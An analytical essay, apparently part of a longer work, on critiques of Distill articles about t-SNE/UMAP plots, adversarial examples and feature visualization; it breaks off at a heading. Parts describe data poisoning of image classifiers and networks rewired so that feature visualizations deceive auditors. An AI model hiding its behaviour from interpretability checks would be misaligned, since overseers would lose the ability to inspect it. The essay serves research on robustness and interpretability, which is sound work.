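Computer Vision News (2016), a trade magazine, quickly reused several of the article's examples in its November issue. The warning also reached some of the scientists who needed it. *All the single cells* (2024), a guide for biologists who study glia, the brain's supporting cells, teaches that the distances between cell types are meaningless in a plot made with UMAP, a 2018 method similar to t-SNE. UMAP has become very popular in single-cell biology, where researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells.

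Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argued that biologists should stop exploring their data with such plots. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full data with its 30 nearest neighbours on the page, using the Jaccard distance:

Jaccard distance = 1 − (neighbours in both sets ÷ neighbours in either set)

The average distance was consistently above 0.7. A distance of 0.7 means that about 14 of the 30 neighbours survived, not 9. Some of the loss happened before the data reached two dimensions, because researchers normally use PCA first to reduce thousands of measurements to a few dozen. The plots also distorted larger-scale relationships. When Chari and Pachter ranked cell types by how close they were to one another, the rankings from the plots had a correlation of 0.4 or less with those from the full data.

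Some distortion is unavoidable because a flat page can hold at most three points that are all equally far from one another. In one dataset of mouse embryo cells, Chari and Pachter found over 2.5 million groups of three to eight nearly equidistant cells. The cells were close together in some groups and far apart in others, but they appeared scattered in much the same way on the page.

Their most practical example involves two programs for merging data from different laboratories. Both programs mixed two sets of pancreas cells about equally well in the full data, but in the UMAP plots one seemed to have mixed them well and the other to have left them apart. A researcher who chose between the programs from the plots would have relied on an artefact.

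The example that caught on, however, was a plot shaped like an elephant. Chari and Pachter made it with Picasso, a program they wrote to force cells into any outline while trying to preserve the distances between them. Picasso's elephant-shaped plots scored about as well as t-SNE and UMAP plots on one measure of the distances between cell types and another of the spread within them. Chari and Pachter concluded that the shapes in the usual plots are arbitrary.

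About 14 months later, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) replied only to this argument in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*. They reproduced the elephant's scores but pointed out that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to preserve. Biologists mostly want to see groups of similar cells. In the t-SNE and UMAP plots, over 90 percent of a cell's nearest neighbours were of the same type, compared with fewer than 62 percent in the elephant and in two-dimensional PCA plots. The original studies had assigned the cell types by clustering the same data, which could have made these scores circular, so Lause and colleagues repeated the test on simulated cells of known type and got the same result.

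Their reply refutes the claim that the plots are no better than an elephant-shaped one, but it doesn't refute most of the other criticisms. Some of its results support those criticisms, since every method kept fewer than 40 percent of a cell's exact ten nearest neighbours. Both sides agree that the plots distort distances and that nobody should use them for measurements, but they disagree about whether a biologist should start from one. Lause and colleagues think such a plot can suggest hypotheses to check in the full data, while Chari and Pachter consider it counterproductive even for that.

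Lause and colleagues remark that the elephant dominated online discussion of the paper. Even in a debate among specialists about misleading pictures, the most memorable picture drew attention to one of the critique's weaker arguments. Lause and colleagues found the weakness by recalculating the scores and adding new measures, which the image itself gave no reason to do.

### Continued misuse

Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers in visual analytics, a field that builds interactive tools for exploring data. Of these, 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. The researchers counted a use as misuse if the task required information that the method doesn't aim to preserve. They considered t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding clusters, outliers or a point's neighbours, but not for judging distances, densities or how far apart labelled classes are. Authors often used each method for the unsuitable tasks.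 In 44 percent of the papers, they didn't explain why they chose their method.

The pattern persisted when Jeon and colleagues left out papers published before 2016, the year of the Distill article, and again when they left out those published before 2019, the year a similar guide to UMAP appeared. This is discouraging, since researchers who build visualizations ought to be among the most likely readers of Distill. But it doesn't show that the article had no effect, because nobody knows how common misuse would have been without it. The classification is also fairly coarse, because almost none of the papers reported their settings and the reviewers had to judge each one mainly by its method. A t-SNE plot with a PCA start and a large perplexity might show distances better than they assumed. About half the uses of PCA and of multidimensional scaling, another distance-preserving method, were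 also misuses, so the problem isn't confined to t-SNE and UMAP.

*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025), a wider survey, found similar mistakes in other sciences. The researchers counted citations in 21,249 papers from outside computer science, mathematics and engineering, and closely read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. Misinterpretation was common, especially when authors described what they saw in a plot. Simple methods such as PCA were much more common in those 71 papers than t-SNE and UMAP, so a guide to t-SNE would have addressed only some of the errors.

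Interviews by Jeon and colleagues suggest why good explanations haven't solved the problem. Of 12 researchers who used these methods, eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a plot that was easy to interpret or looked good, and four did so without understanding what the settings did. The Distill article advises readers to look at several perplexities. These researchers compared several versions but kept the one with the clearest clusters, which risks the same false discoveries as any other unreported search through data. Three participants chose UMAP because they feared that reviewers would object to a less familiar method. Learning that UMAP distorts distances is of little use to an author with that worry unless the reviewers know it too.

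Jeon and colleagues also interviewed eight experts on dimensionality reduction. Five blamed polished, well-maintained software that makes t-SNE and UMAP much easier to run than the alternatives, and two suspected that people prefer pictures with well-separated clusters. Biologists have begun to build checks into the software instead of relying on warnings. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* describes a test that flags cells whose positions on the plot are unreliable and helps users choose better settings.

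In a 2025 version of their paper, Jeon and colleagues went further and proposed, somewhat reluctantly, that software choose the method and settings for a given task. By 2026 they were less sure how much to automate, because people who don't have to make these choices may never learn what the plots can show.

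## The 2019 Distill discussion of adversarial examples

In August 2019, nearly three years after publishing the t-SNE article, Distill tried a new way of handling criticism. It invited researchers to test a widely discussed paper, then published their comments with the authors' replies.

The paper was about adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered very slightly to make a neural network answer wrongly. An attacker might change the pixels of a dog photograph so little that people see no difference, yet a network that had recognized the dog now classifies it as a plane. Other networks often misclassify the same altered photograph, even if they were trained separately. Researchers call this transfer.

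### Fragile patterns that predict the label

In May 2019, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples are caused partly by patterns in the images. Many researchers had treated them as faults in the network, caused for instance by fitting accidents of the training data. Training rewards a network only for getting labels right, so the network will use any pattern that predicts them, including patterns people can't see. If such a pattern is fragile, an attacker can reverse it without visibly changing the picture.

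In this debate, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number. Ilyas and colleagues scale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, the label y is +1 for one and −1 for the other, and two formulas describe how well a feature predicts it:

usefulness = average of y × f(x)

robust usefulness = average of the lowest value of y × f(x + δ) that an attacker can reach

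Here x is the image and δ is any allowed small change to it. A useful, non-robust feature has positive usefulness but negative robust usefulness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ear shape has a usefulness of 0.5 and an attacker can shift its score by 0.1, so its robust usefulness is 0.4. A faint texture with a usefulness of 0.3 that an attacker can shift by 0.8 has a robust usefulness of −0.5, so under attack it points to the wrong class.

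To test whether networks learn from such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training photograph until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then relabeled it as that class. A person would see dogs labeled as planes in the new training set. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. In one version they chose each wrong class at random, and in the other they used a fixed rule that gave all images of one class the same wrong label.

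| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, so guessing would be right about 10 percent of the time. The new networks did far better, even though every label they had learned from looked wrong. They must have learned about the real classes from something in the tiny alterations.

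The other experiment started from a network that had gone through adversarial training, which is training on attacked images to resist attacks. For each training photograph, Ilyas and colleagues took an unrelated image and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activations in the robust network's second-to-last layer. This "robustified" image should contain mainly the features that the robust network uses. A new network trained on such images in the ordinary way resisted attacks fairly well. As a control, the researchers also built images from an ordinary network. A new network trained on those was accurate but had almost no resistance, so the procedure alone doesn't produce robustness.

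### Three months of invited experiments

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) appeared in Distill on 6 August, exactly three months after the original paper, and contained six comments on it. Ferenc Huszár, who discussed papers on his own blog, had suggested that Distill publish a discussion article. Chris Olah edited it, and Ludwig Schubert assembled it. Some of the commenters were already investigating the paper's results, and the journal approached others as experts. Everyone could respond to everyone else before the final version appeared.

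Some commenters spent weeks repeating experiments and running new ones, and none of the attempted replications failed. Some changed their minds, occasionally more than once. Gabriel Goh of OpenAI and Preetum Nakkiran of OpenAI and Harvard had both been sceptical, but each rebuilt the relabeled-image experiment from scratch and got it to work. Nakkiran also trained networks on the robustified images and found that they had some resistance to attack.

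The authors had released their code, networks and datasets, which made replication much easier. Replication was especially valuable because researchers who study attacks must also test their own defences, and even careful researchers can make a network look robust by attacking it too weakly.

### Goh: some of the signal was not fragile

Goh asked whether the relabeled images taught the new network only fragile features. An attack might also shift a robust feature slightly towards the wrong class, and a network might learn from these shifts. He called this "robust feature leakage".

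The authors' reply gives an example of how a network could learn a robust feature from attacked images with random labels. Suppose the feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can move it by 0.1 toward the assigned label. Half the images labeled "cat" show cats and half show dogs, so the feature averages 0 before the attack and 0.1 afterwards. For images labeled "dog", it averages −0.1 after the attack. A network can learn from this that positive values mean cat, which is correct for normal photographs.

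The fixed rule prevents this. If every cat gets the label "dog", the feature still equals 0.9 in those images after the attack. A network that relied on the feature would learn that positive values mean dog and then do badly on normal photographs.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured the leakage using ten simple features from a robust linear model. He proved how well these features withstood small changes, then trained a linear classifier on the relabeled CIFAR-10 images using only those features. With random labels, the classifier reached 23.5 percent accuracy on the normal test images, which Goh describes as "out of 88%". With the fixed rule, it reached 6.81 percent out of 44 percent, which is worse than guessing. He concluded that readers should treat the random-label result with caution but that the fixed-rule result was better supported.

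The 88 percent seems to be a mistake. The paper gives 63.3 percent for random labels on CIFAR-10, while 87.9 percent is its result for Restricted ImageNet. Leakage looks more important when compared with the CIFAR-10 result. If guessing gives 10 percent, Goh's classifier beat guessing by 13.5 points and the full network beat it by 53.3, so the robust features could account for about a quarter of the gain instead of about a sixth. Goh's page still has the 88 percent, and the authors' reply doesn't mention it. So an unusually thorough review can still miss an error that anyone could have found by checking the paper's table.

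Goh called his result a weak lower bound, since a more complex model might extract more from robust features. The result also shows only that such cues were available in the images, not how much the original network used them. The authors accepted the concern and said it was one of their reasons for making the fixed-rule dataset.

### Nakkiran: adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran challenged the claim in the paper's title. The standard attack changes an image in small steps, each chosen to make the network favour the wrong class. If the wrong class is "plane", some steps might make a photo of a dog bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. That change would contain real information about planes.

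In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) looked for changes without such information. He trained ten more networks for the same task and chose each step to reduce the sum of two errors:

error of the target network on the wrong class + average error of the ten other networks on the true class

The altered image therefore had to fool one network while the others still classified it correctly. Nakkiran then tested it on a network not used in the attack, and repeated the training experiment using wrong labels assigned by the fixed rule. The table gives his results for attacks that limit the change to each pixel.

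| | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a new network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on the altered images: gives the true class | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on the altered images: gives the shifted wrong class | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Both attacks almost always fooled the network they targeted, but Nakkiran's almost never fooled other networks. A network trained on his images learned nothing useful about the real classes, only what a person would have learned from the same mislabeled pictures. The standard attack was the baseline, and its results showed that his experiment could detect useful features when they were present.

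Nakkiran also built a problem that, he argued, has no fragile pattern under any reasonable definition. Each image is all black or all white with a little noise, and 10 percent of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. A large network trained until it had memorized nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, could be fooled by changes of 0.01. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. So this weakness came from memorizing the wrong labels, not from any pattern in the images.

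Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had never meant to deny that adversarial examples can be bugs. They argued that fixing the bugs wouldn't be enough, because networks would still rely on fragile but useful features. They also took Nakkiran's result as support for their view. If networks learn nothing from altered images that don't transfer, then transfer probably does depend on shared features. In their paper, network designs that learned more from the relabeled images were also easier to fool with attacks made for another network, and Nakkiran's examples fitted that trend.

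The authors' reply is less secure where it claims that networks trained on their fixed-rule images follow the fragile features more than the robust ones, which wouldn't happen if the attacks contained only a little useful information. Nakkiran's replication supports this for attacks that limit the overall size of the change, where the network gave the true class 33.2 percent of the time and the shifted class 27.3 percent. For attacks that limit the change to each pixel, the result was reversed, with 23.7 percent for the true class and 40.4 percent for the shifted class. The fragile features were clearly useful in both cases, but whether the network followed them more than the robust ones depended on the attack.

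Nakkiran also drew a consequence from the paper that its main argument hadn't mentioned. By shifting the names of the classes, he showed that someone could secretly alter every training image, leave all the labels correct, and still make a network trained on them give systematically wrong answers. He calculated that the network would give the answer the attacker wanted 43.7 percent of the time, a figure he took from the paper's table. This is close to what Victor hoped readers would do with an argument, although Nakkiran did it by reasoning from a printed number.

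### A loose definition and other comments

Both critics objected to the definition of a feature. Nakkiran called it vacuous because it allows any function. For every robust feature, one can define another that agrees with it on all real images but reverses when an image changes slightly. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features, so we learn nothing about the data from finding them.

Goh found a related problem with simple algebra. For a linear feature, which is a weighted sum of the pixels, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that

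robust usefulness = usefulness − ε × sensitivity

where ε is the size of the largest allowed change and sensitivity is how far the score moves per unit of change. Now mix a useful, robust feature with a useless, very sensitive one. In an invented case, the first has a usefulness of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 1, the second has 0 and 20, and ε is 0.05. If the two are unrelated, an equal mixture has a usefulness of about 0.35 and a sensitivity of about 14, so its robust usefulness is about −0.35. By the paper's definition this is a useful, non-robust feature, but all its usefulness comes from the robust part.

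The authors agreed that their definition allowed mixtures of useful and useless parts, but argued that their experiment ruled out mixtures as the explanation. An attack on a mixture would reverse only the useless part, leaving the useful part attached to the wrong label, so a network trained on images labeled by a fixed rule would fail on normal photographs. The network did well, so the attacks must have reversed something useful. This argument seems right, which means the evidence was stronger than the theory meant to describe it.

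Eric Wallace of the Allen Institute for AI suggested that a new network might only be copying the old one through its labels. He trained networks on another network's mistakes, and on its answers to images from an unrelated dataset, and found that they also learned to classify normal test images. The authors replied that the new network copies the old one's features, which was what they had claimed all along. For example, a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs will label a horse on grass as a frog, and another network can learn the same association from that mistake. Their reply answers Wallace's objection to the main claim, but his experiments still show that networks can learn from apparently wrong labels without adversarial examples.

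The remaining comments were less critical. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer wanted researchers to study all the superficial patterns that networks rely on, instead of concentrating on attacks that make tiny changes to an image. The authors fully agreed that a wider notion of robustness would become important. Reiichiro Nakano studied style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the style of a painting and had worked well mainly with an older network called VGG. He got it to work with a network of a different design after adversarially training that network. The authors ran new experiments in response and found that VGG's early layers, which style transfer uses, were almost as hard to disturb as those of a robust network.

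### What changed in the paper

Ilyas and colleagues revised the paper on 12 August, six days after the discussion appeared. In a footnote on the second page of the revised version, they acknowledge that adversarial examples may also have other causes and cite Nakkiran's construction. They cite Goh's measurement of leakage in another footnote, and remark after the definitions that these don't quite capture the intended idea. Readers of the paper can therefore find the main criticisms in it, which was not true of the t-SNE article.

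Nakkiran wrote that many people understood the paper to claim that adversarial examples are not bugs, which is the literal meaning of its title, "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features." The authors replied by listing "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs" among the claims they had not intended to make, but they kept the title. Its clear wording had led readers to a stronger conclusion than the experiments supported, but it also gave Nakkiran a definite claim to test.

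The case provides little evidence about figures that readers can manipulate. The paper under discussion was an ordinary one with static illustrations, and no slider could have produced Nakkiran's attack. He and Goh needed precise descriptions of the experiments, access to the same data and time to train new networks. The discussion is better evidence for the value of clear statements, open data and inviting capable critics to spend time on a paper.

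When Distill stopped taking submissions in 2021, its editors drew a similar lesson from their discussion articles. They wrote that reviewers will spend "orders of magnitude more energy" if a review matters to the field and counts as a scientific contribution. This is their impression, not a measurement, but weeks of new experiments are far more scrutiny than most papers get. This paper was already famous, though, and some commenters were working on it anyway. An obscure paper with equally weak points might not have attracted them.

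### Later tests

Later researchers have mostly reproduced the original results but disagreed about what they mean. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon found that fragile features are often entangled with robust ones, so an alteration that looks like noise may still relate to something a person would recognize.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* whether fragile features are useful for anything besides learning from labels. They made versions of CIFAR-10 containing mainly robust or mainly fragile features, and trained networks on them with three methods that don't use labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. They then tested how accurately a simple classifier could recognize the classes from what each network had learned, and divided this accuracy by the accuracy after training on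 normal images. The lowest ratio across the three methods and ordinary training with labels was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for fragile features.

Ilyas and colleagues claimed only that fragile features help a network predict labels, and Li and colleagues confirmed that they do. Li and colleagues also conclude that these features are shortcuts for one way of learning and not real features, but this changes the meaning of "useful". Their result limits how widely the original claim applies but does not overturn it.

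They also ran stronger attacks on networks trained on robustified images and found that these networks had little resistance left. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. When an attack could change each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255, a network trained on robustified images got 2.0 percent right, compared with 61.6 percent for an adversarially trained network. At 3 steps, the robustified images still helped a lot: the network trained on them got 42.2 percent right, compared with 3.7 percent for an ordinary network. Crawford and colleagues think ordinary training finds fragile features again in the robustified images. The original experiment therefore showed that changing the data can make a network more robust, but not that it can replace adversarial training.

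The same study gives the best available answer on whether adversarial examples are bugs or features. Crawford and colleagues repeated both the relabeling experiment and Nakkiran's version, with similar results. They then attacked one network and checked whether the altered image also changed the outputs of four others with the same design but different random starting weights. If those outputs barely changed, the attack had probably exploited a quirk of the target and not a pattern in the data. This happened in about 40 percent of the successful attacks on an ordinary network when changes were limited to 3 steps, but in only 0.2 percent when the limit was 8. Bugs are therefore common among the weakest attacks, while stronger standard attacks mostly use features. Crawford and colleagues caution that bugs and features probably lie on a continuum.

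Nobody has settled why networks have these weaknesses. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that an important cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. An attacker can then disturb one feature by slightly activating many others. In small artificial networks, more superposition made attacks more effective, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image network, they could test only whether adversarial training reduced superposition, and only indirectly. They note at the end of the paper that they corrected an error in their plotting code that had exaggerated one of their results. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) develops a similar account.

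Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connected this idea to the 2019 paper. He gave a small network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and adversarial training made it drop exactly the 70 weak ones. This is not very surprising, since he had made the weak features one-thirtieth as strong as the others, and the network's task was to reconstruct its input rather than classify it.

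Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a rival, geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They estimated how many independent directions of variation there are among the images that a network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat". For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, they found about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with 10 to 20 for real photographs of a class. Nearly every image is therefore close to one that the network would classify as a cat. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had fewer such directions. This correlation fits their explanation, but it doesn't show whether having fewer directions makes a network more robust or the reverse.

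Researchers still use the 2019 distinction. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 2,140 unaltered photographs out of 50,000 that an ordinary network got wrong and a robust one got right. Removing fine detail corrected the ordinary network's answer on up to 31.8 percent of them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fragile features can mislead a network even without an attack.

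Goh and Nakkiran needed three months and new experiments to find the main weaknesses, and the paper acknowledged them within a week of publication. Li and colleagues published their challenge four years later, and Crawford and colleagues published theirs in January 2026. Both challenges also required training new networks. Distill's discussion page includes the six original comments and the authors' replies, but it doesn't link to either later test.

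## Feature visualization: Distill's images tested on people and networks

Feature visualization makes pictures that seem to explain a network, using the same procedure that turns a dog photograph into an adversarial example. A program starts from random noise and calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect a chosen neuron's activation. It changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, then repeats. The finished image usually activates the neuron much more strongly than photographs do.

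Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, showed Distill's readers how to get good pictures this way. They used InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, a network that had learned to classify photographs from a large collection called ImageNet. Their pictures show edges and textures for neurons in the early layers, and dog faces, balls and cars for later ones. (Most of the pictures, and most of the tests below, concern channels. A channel is one detector repeated at every position in the image, and it is simpler to call it a neuron here.)

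### Where the picture gets its look

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), which still uses the technique, writes the goal as a formula:

x* = argmax over x of [L(x) − λ × R(x)]

L(x) is the activation that image x produces, and R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural, called a regularizer. The number λ sets the penalty's weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a noisy image has an activation of 10 and a penalty of 20, while a smoother one has an activation of 8 and a penalty of 4. If λ is 0, the noisy image scores higher, 10 to 8. If λ is 0.2, the smoother image scores higher, 7.2 to 6, although the neuron responds to it less. The researcher chooses λ, so the picture depends partly on their idea of what an image should look like.

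Some choice like this is unavoidable, because without regularization the program produces noise full of fine, meaningless patterns, which *Feature Visualization* links to adversarial examples. Most of the article's own pictures relied on random transformations instead of an explicit penalty. Over 2,560 steps, the program kept shifting, rotating and resizing the image slightly, so that only patterns that survived these changes could build up. It also treated the image as a mixture of waves and held back the finest ones.

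The article describes the options as a spectrum. Blurring suppresses noise but also discourages real edges. An image generator trained on photographs gives the most realistic pictures, but nobody can be sure which details came from the network and which from the generator. At the far end, the researcher searches the dataset for photographs that activate the neuron instead of making images.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argued that optimized images have an advantage over photographs because they separate what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it. This might matter for one of InceptionV1's curve-detecting neurons. Many of the photographs that activate it most are of clocks, so someone who saw only those might call it a clock detector, whereas the optimized images show curves.

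### From pictures of neurons to claims about circuits

*Feature Visualization* (2017), Google Research's blog post announcing the article, said the team could visualize what every neuron in the network detects. The article itself was more careful, warning that even a genuine example may show only one facet of what a neuron responds to, and that feature visualization by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". It also linked to pictures of every channel in the network and the code that made them. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) announced notebooks that let readers reproduce the pictures in a follow-up article by clicking a button.

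In March 2020 the pictures became evidence for a larger theory. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims in *Zoom In* that they called speculative: networks consist of understandable features, the weights connect these into understandable circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. They admitted that their evidence for the last claim was anecdotal. The essay opened Distill's Circuits thread, a series of short articles with room for critical commentary. *Thread* (Cammarata, Carter and colleagues, 2020) describes the series as a living document.

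The theory's best-supported example was a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at a different angle. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments for it, only one of which was feature visualization. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) and *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) supplied much of the other evidence.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Photographs at many levels of activation | Strong activations come from curves at the expected angle, weaker ones from flatter or tilted curves |
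| Rotated photographs | As one neuron's activation falls, that of the neuron for the next angle rises |
| Computer-drawn curves | Activations up to 24 standard deviations above average, regardless of color |
| The network's weights | Weights from an earlier curve detector form the shape of the curve |
| Neurons with weights set by hand | They respond much like the real ones across a range of angles and sizes |

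*Curve Detectors* tests whether an image that activates a neuron very strongly represents the neuron's ordinary behavior. Nick Cammarata sorted over 800 photographs by hand without seeing how strongly each activated one of the neurons. Strong activations matched his labels well, but they are very rare, and most of the photographs with curves seemed to produce a weak activation or none.

The team therefore weighted each activation by how often it occurs, so an activation of 10 that occurs once in 100 images counts as much as an activation of 1 that occurs ten times. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55 percent of the total. The team suspected that much of the rest came from labelling errors, because pictures of what had activated the neuron showed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. They may be right, but those pictures were also feature visualizations, so they were not an independent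 check.

The drawn curves also exposed a weakness. Barely visible changes in angle or curvature could move the activation by several standard deviations, and the article calls the neurons "fragile and non-robust". Reporting this was commendable in a paper meant to persuade sceptics. The optimized images alone, which all show neat curves, would not have revealed this fragility.

### Are photographs more informative?

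Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues in Tübingen, Germany, then tested whether the pictures help people predict what a neuron will do (*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, 2020). They showed participants nine images that strongly activated an InceptionV1 neuron and nine that did the opposite, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Some trials used feature visualizations as the examples, and others used photographs, which the researchers had intended as a simple baseline. To their surprise, participants chose correctly more often with the photographs, and were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster.

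One objection is that the photographs had an unfair advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations should help people predict how a network handles natural images. That seems right, but a participant could choose correctly for the wrong reason. Someone who has seen nine clocks can pick out a tenth without realizing that the neuron responds to their curved shape.

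In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether optimized images isolate what causes a neuron to activate. They took a photograph that strongly activated a neuron and made two copies, each with a square patch hiding a different area. One patch reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the neuron more. If optimized images do isolate causes, they should have an advantage in this task.

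| Experiment | Optimized images | Photographs | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two photographs, 10 people | 82% | 92% | near 50% |
| The same task repeated, 23 people | 72% | 91% | – |
| Choosing between two patches, 50 people per condition | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

The optimized images did no better than photographs on the patch task, and neither helped much. Someone who always chose the copy that left the main object visible would have scored 63 percent without seeing any examples. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and did only slightly better than the online workers. The patches were all the same size and shape, so a finer test might find a difference, but this one did not support the 2017 article's main argument for optimized images.

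The advantage of photographs on the simpler task extended to other networks. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected over 130,000 responses about 767 neurons and other units in nine networks. Photographs helped people more than optimized images wherever the researchers compared the two, even in a network whose adversarial training had made the optimized images more useful. Scores fell sharply when the two test photographs activated a unit less extremely, so even photographs give people only a rough understanding of the units.

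In May 2026, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues reported a flaw in this kind of test in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. As a control, they replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, which should reveal almost nothing about the neuron. People still chose correctly 60.0 percent of the time for one network and 53.6 percent for another. They could rule out the test photograph that resembled the weakly activating examples.

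Differences in baseline matter when comparing networks. The first network scored 83 percent in the earlier study and the second 80 percent, but the second is further above its own baseline. These differences probably don't overturn the comparison between photographs and optimized images. Borowski and colleagues also ran versions without weakly activating examples, and people still did better with photographs. When shown a single strongly activating example, people scored 73 percent if it was a photograph and about 64 percent if it was an optimized image.

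There is therefore good evidence that feature visualizations are less informative than plain examples for predicting which photographs activate a neuron. The two were about equally useful for predicting the effect of hiding part of a photograph. In both tasks, people who saw feature visualizations did better than people who saw no examples.

### Networks built to deceive

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) deliberately made feature visualizations misleading in two ways. In one, they added a small circuit to InceptionV1, with a classifier that distinguishes photographs from the artificial images that appear during feature visualization. The circuit passes on the activation of a neuron that responds to feathers when the input is a photograph, and of one that responds to donuts when the input is artificial. A visualization of the combined neuron therefore shows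 donuts, although the neuron responds to feathers in ordinary photographs.

They rewired the entire last layer this way, and a small change could make the visualizations show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. In a second network, they added components that are inactive on photographs and respond only to the unusually high activations that optimized images produce. All 512 neurons in one layer then had nearly identical visualizations, and accuracy didn't change.

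These networks prove that the pictures can be entirely unrelated to how a network normally behaves. A company that wanted to hide something about its network could fool an auditor who relied on feature visualization. But both tricks require control of the network, and nobody had tampered with the network in the Distill articles.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that even an ideal visualization can't guarantee a smaller maximum error than guessing the midpoint, for neural networks in general. Their ideal visualization shows the viewer the images with the highest and lowest possible activation, along with both numbers. Suppose these are 10 and 0. A viewer who guesses 5 for every other image will never be wrong by more than 5. No method of predicting activations from the two images can guarantee a smaller error, because there is always a network with the same two extremes for which the method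 is off by at least 5 on some image. The viewer can't even be sure whether a new image's activation is closer to the highest or the lowest.

This worst-case result rules out guarantees, but it doesn't show that the pictures usually mislead, and the experiments with people suggest that they carry some information. The same reasoning applies to photographs, since a few of them can't determine the behavior of an unknown function either.

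### Do they mislead in ordinary networks?

Geirhos and colleagues studied an unaltered network, InceptionV1, by comparing the activations that different images produce in each layer. They used neurons in the last layer because each is known to stand for a class, such as "cat". For each layer, they scored how similar the activations from a class's visualization were to those from photographs of that class. A score of 1 means they were as similar as the photographs' activations are to one another, and 0 means they were no more similar than activations from photographs of a different class.

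The visualizations' similarity scores were close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations don't explain how networks process natural images, and recommend using them to explore but not to confirm.

The recommendation is sensible, but the conclusion is broader than the evidence. The check covers one method and the last layer of one network, and it measures whether the network processes a picture normally, not whether a viewer draws a false conclusion from it. The network could process a strange picture of a cat abnormally, and a viewer could still correctly conclude that the neuron responds to cats.

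The original article gives a more direct example of a misleading picture. One optimized image shows eyes and downward curves, which suggests that the neuron detects the tops of dogs' heads. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several different images, some had no eyes and one had upward curves. They concluded that the neuron mostly responds to fur texture. Photographs broadly supported this, including one of a spoon with a similar color and texture. So a single image was misleading in an ordinary network, though more images and photographs were enough to correct the mistake.

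In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) found the same mixture of accuracy and exaggeration when they visualized a model that predicts human brain activity, a case where the answers were known in advance. The method identified the right kind of feature, with images that grew larger in scale and more complex across successive visual areas, as neuroscientists would expect. But the images were far from typical examples. Those for the area that responds to faces drove its predicted activity about four times as high as a photograph of a face did.

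The evidence shows that optimized images can mislead in ordinary networks and that networks process at least some of them abnormally. Nobody has shown how often a careful reader of the Distill articles would reach a false conclusion about a neuron.

### The case for the original articles

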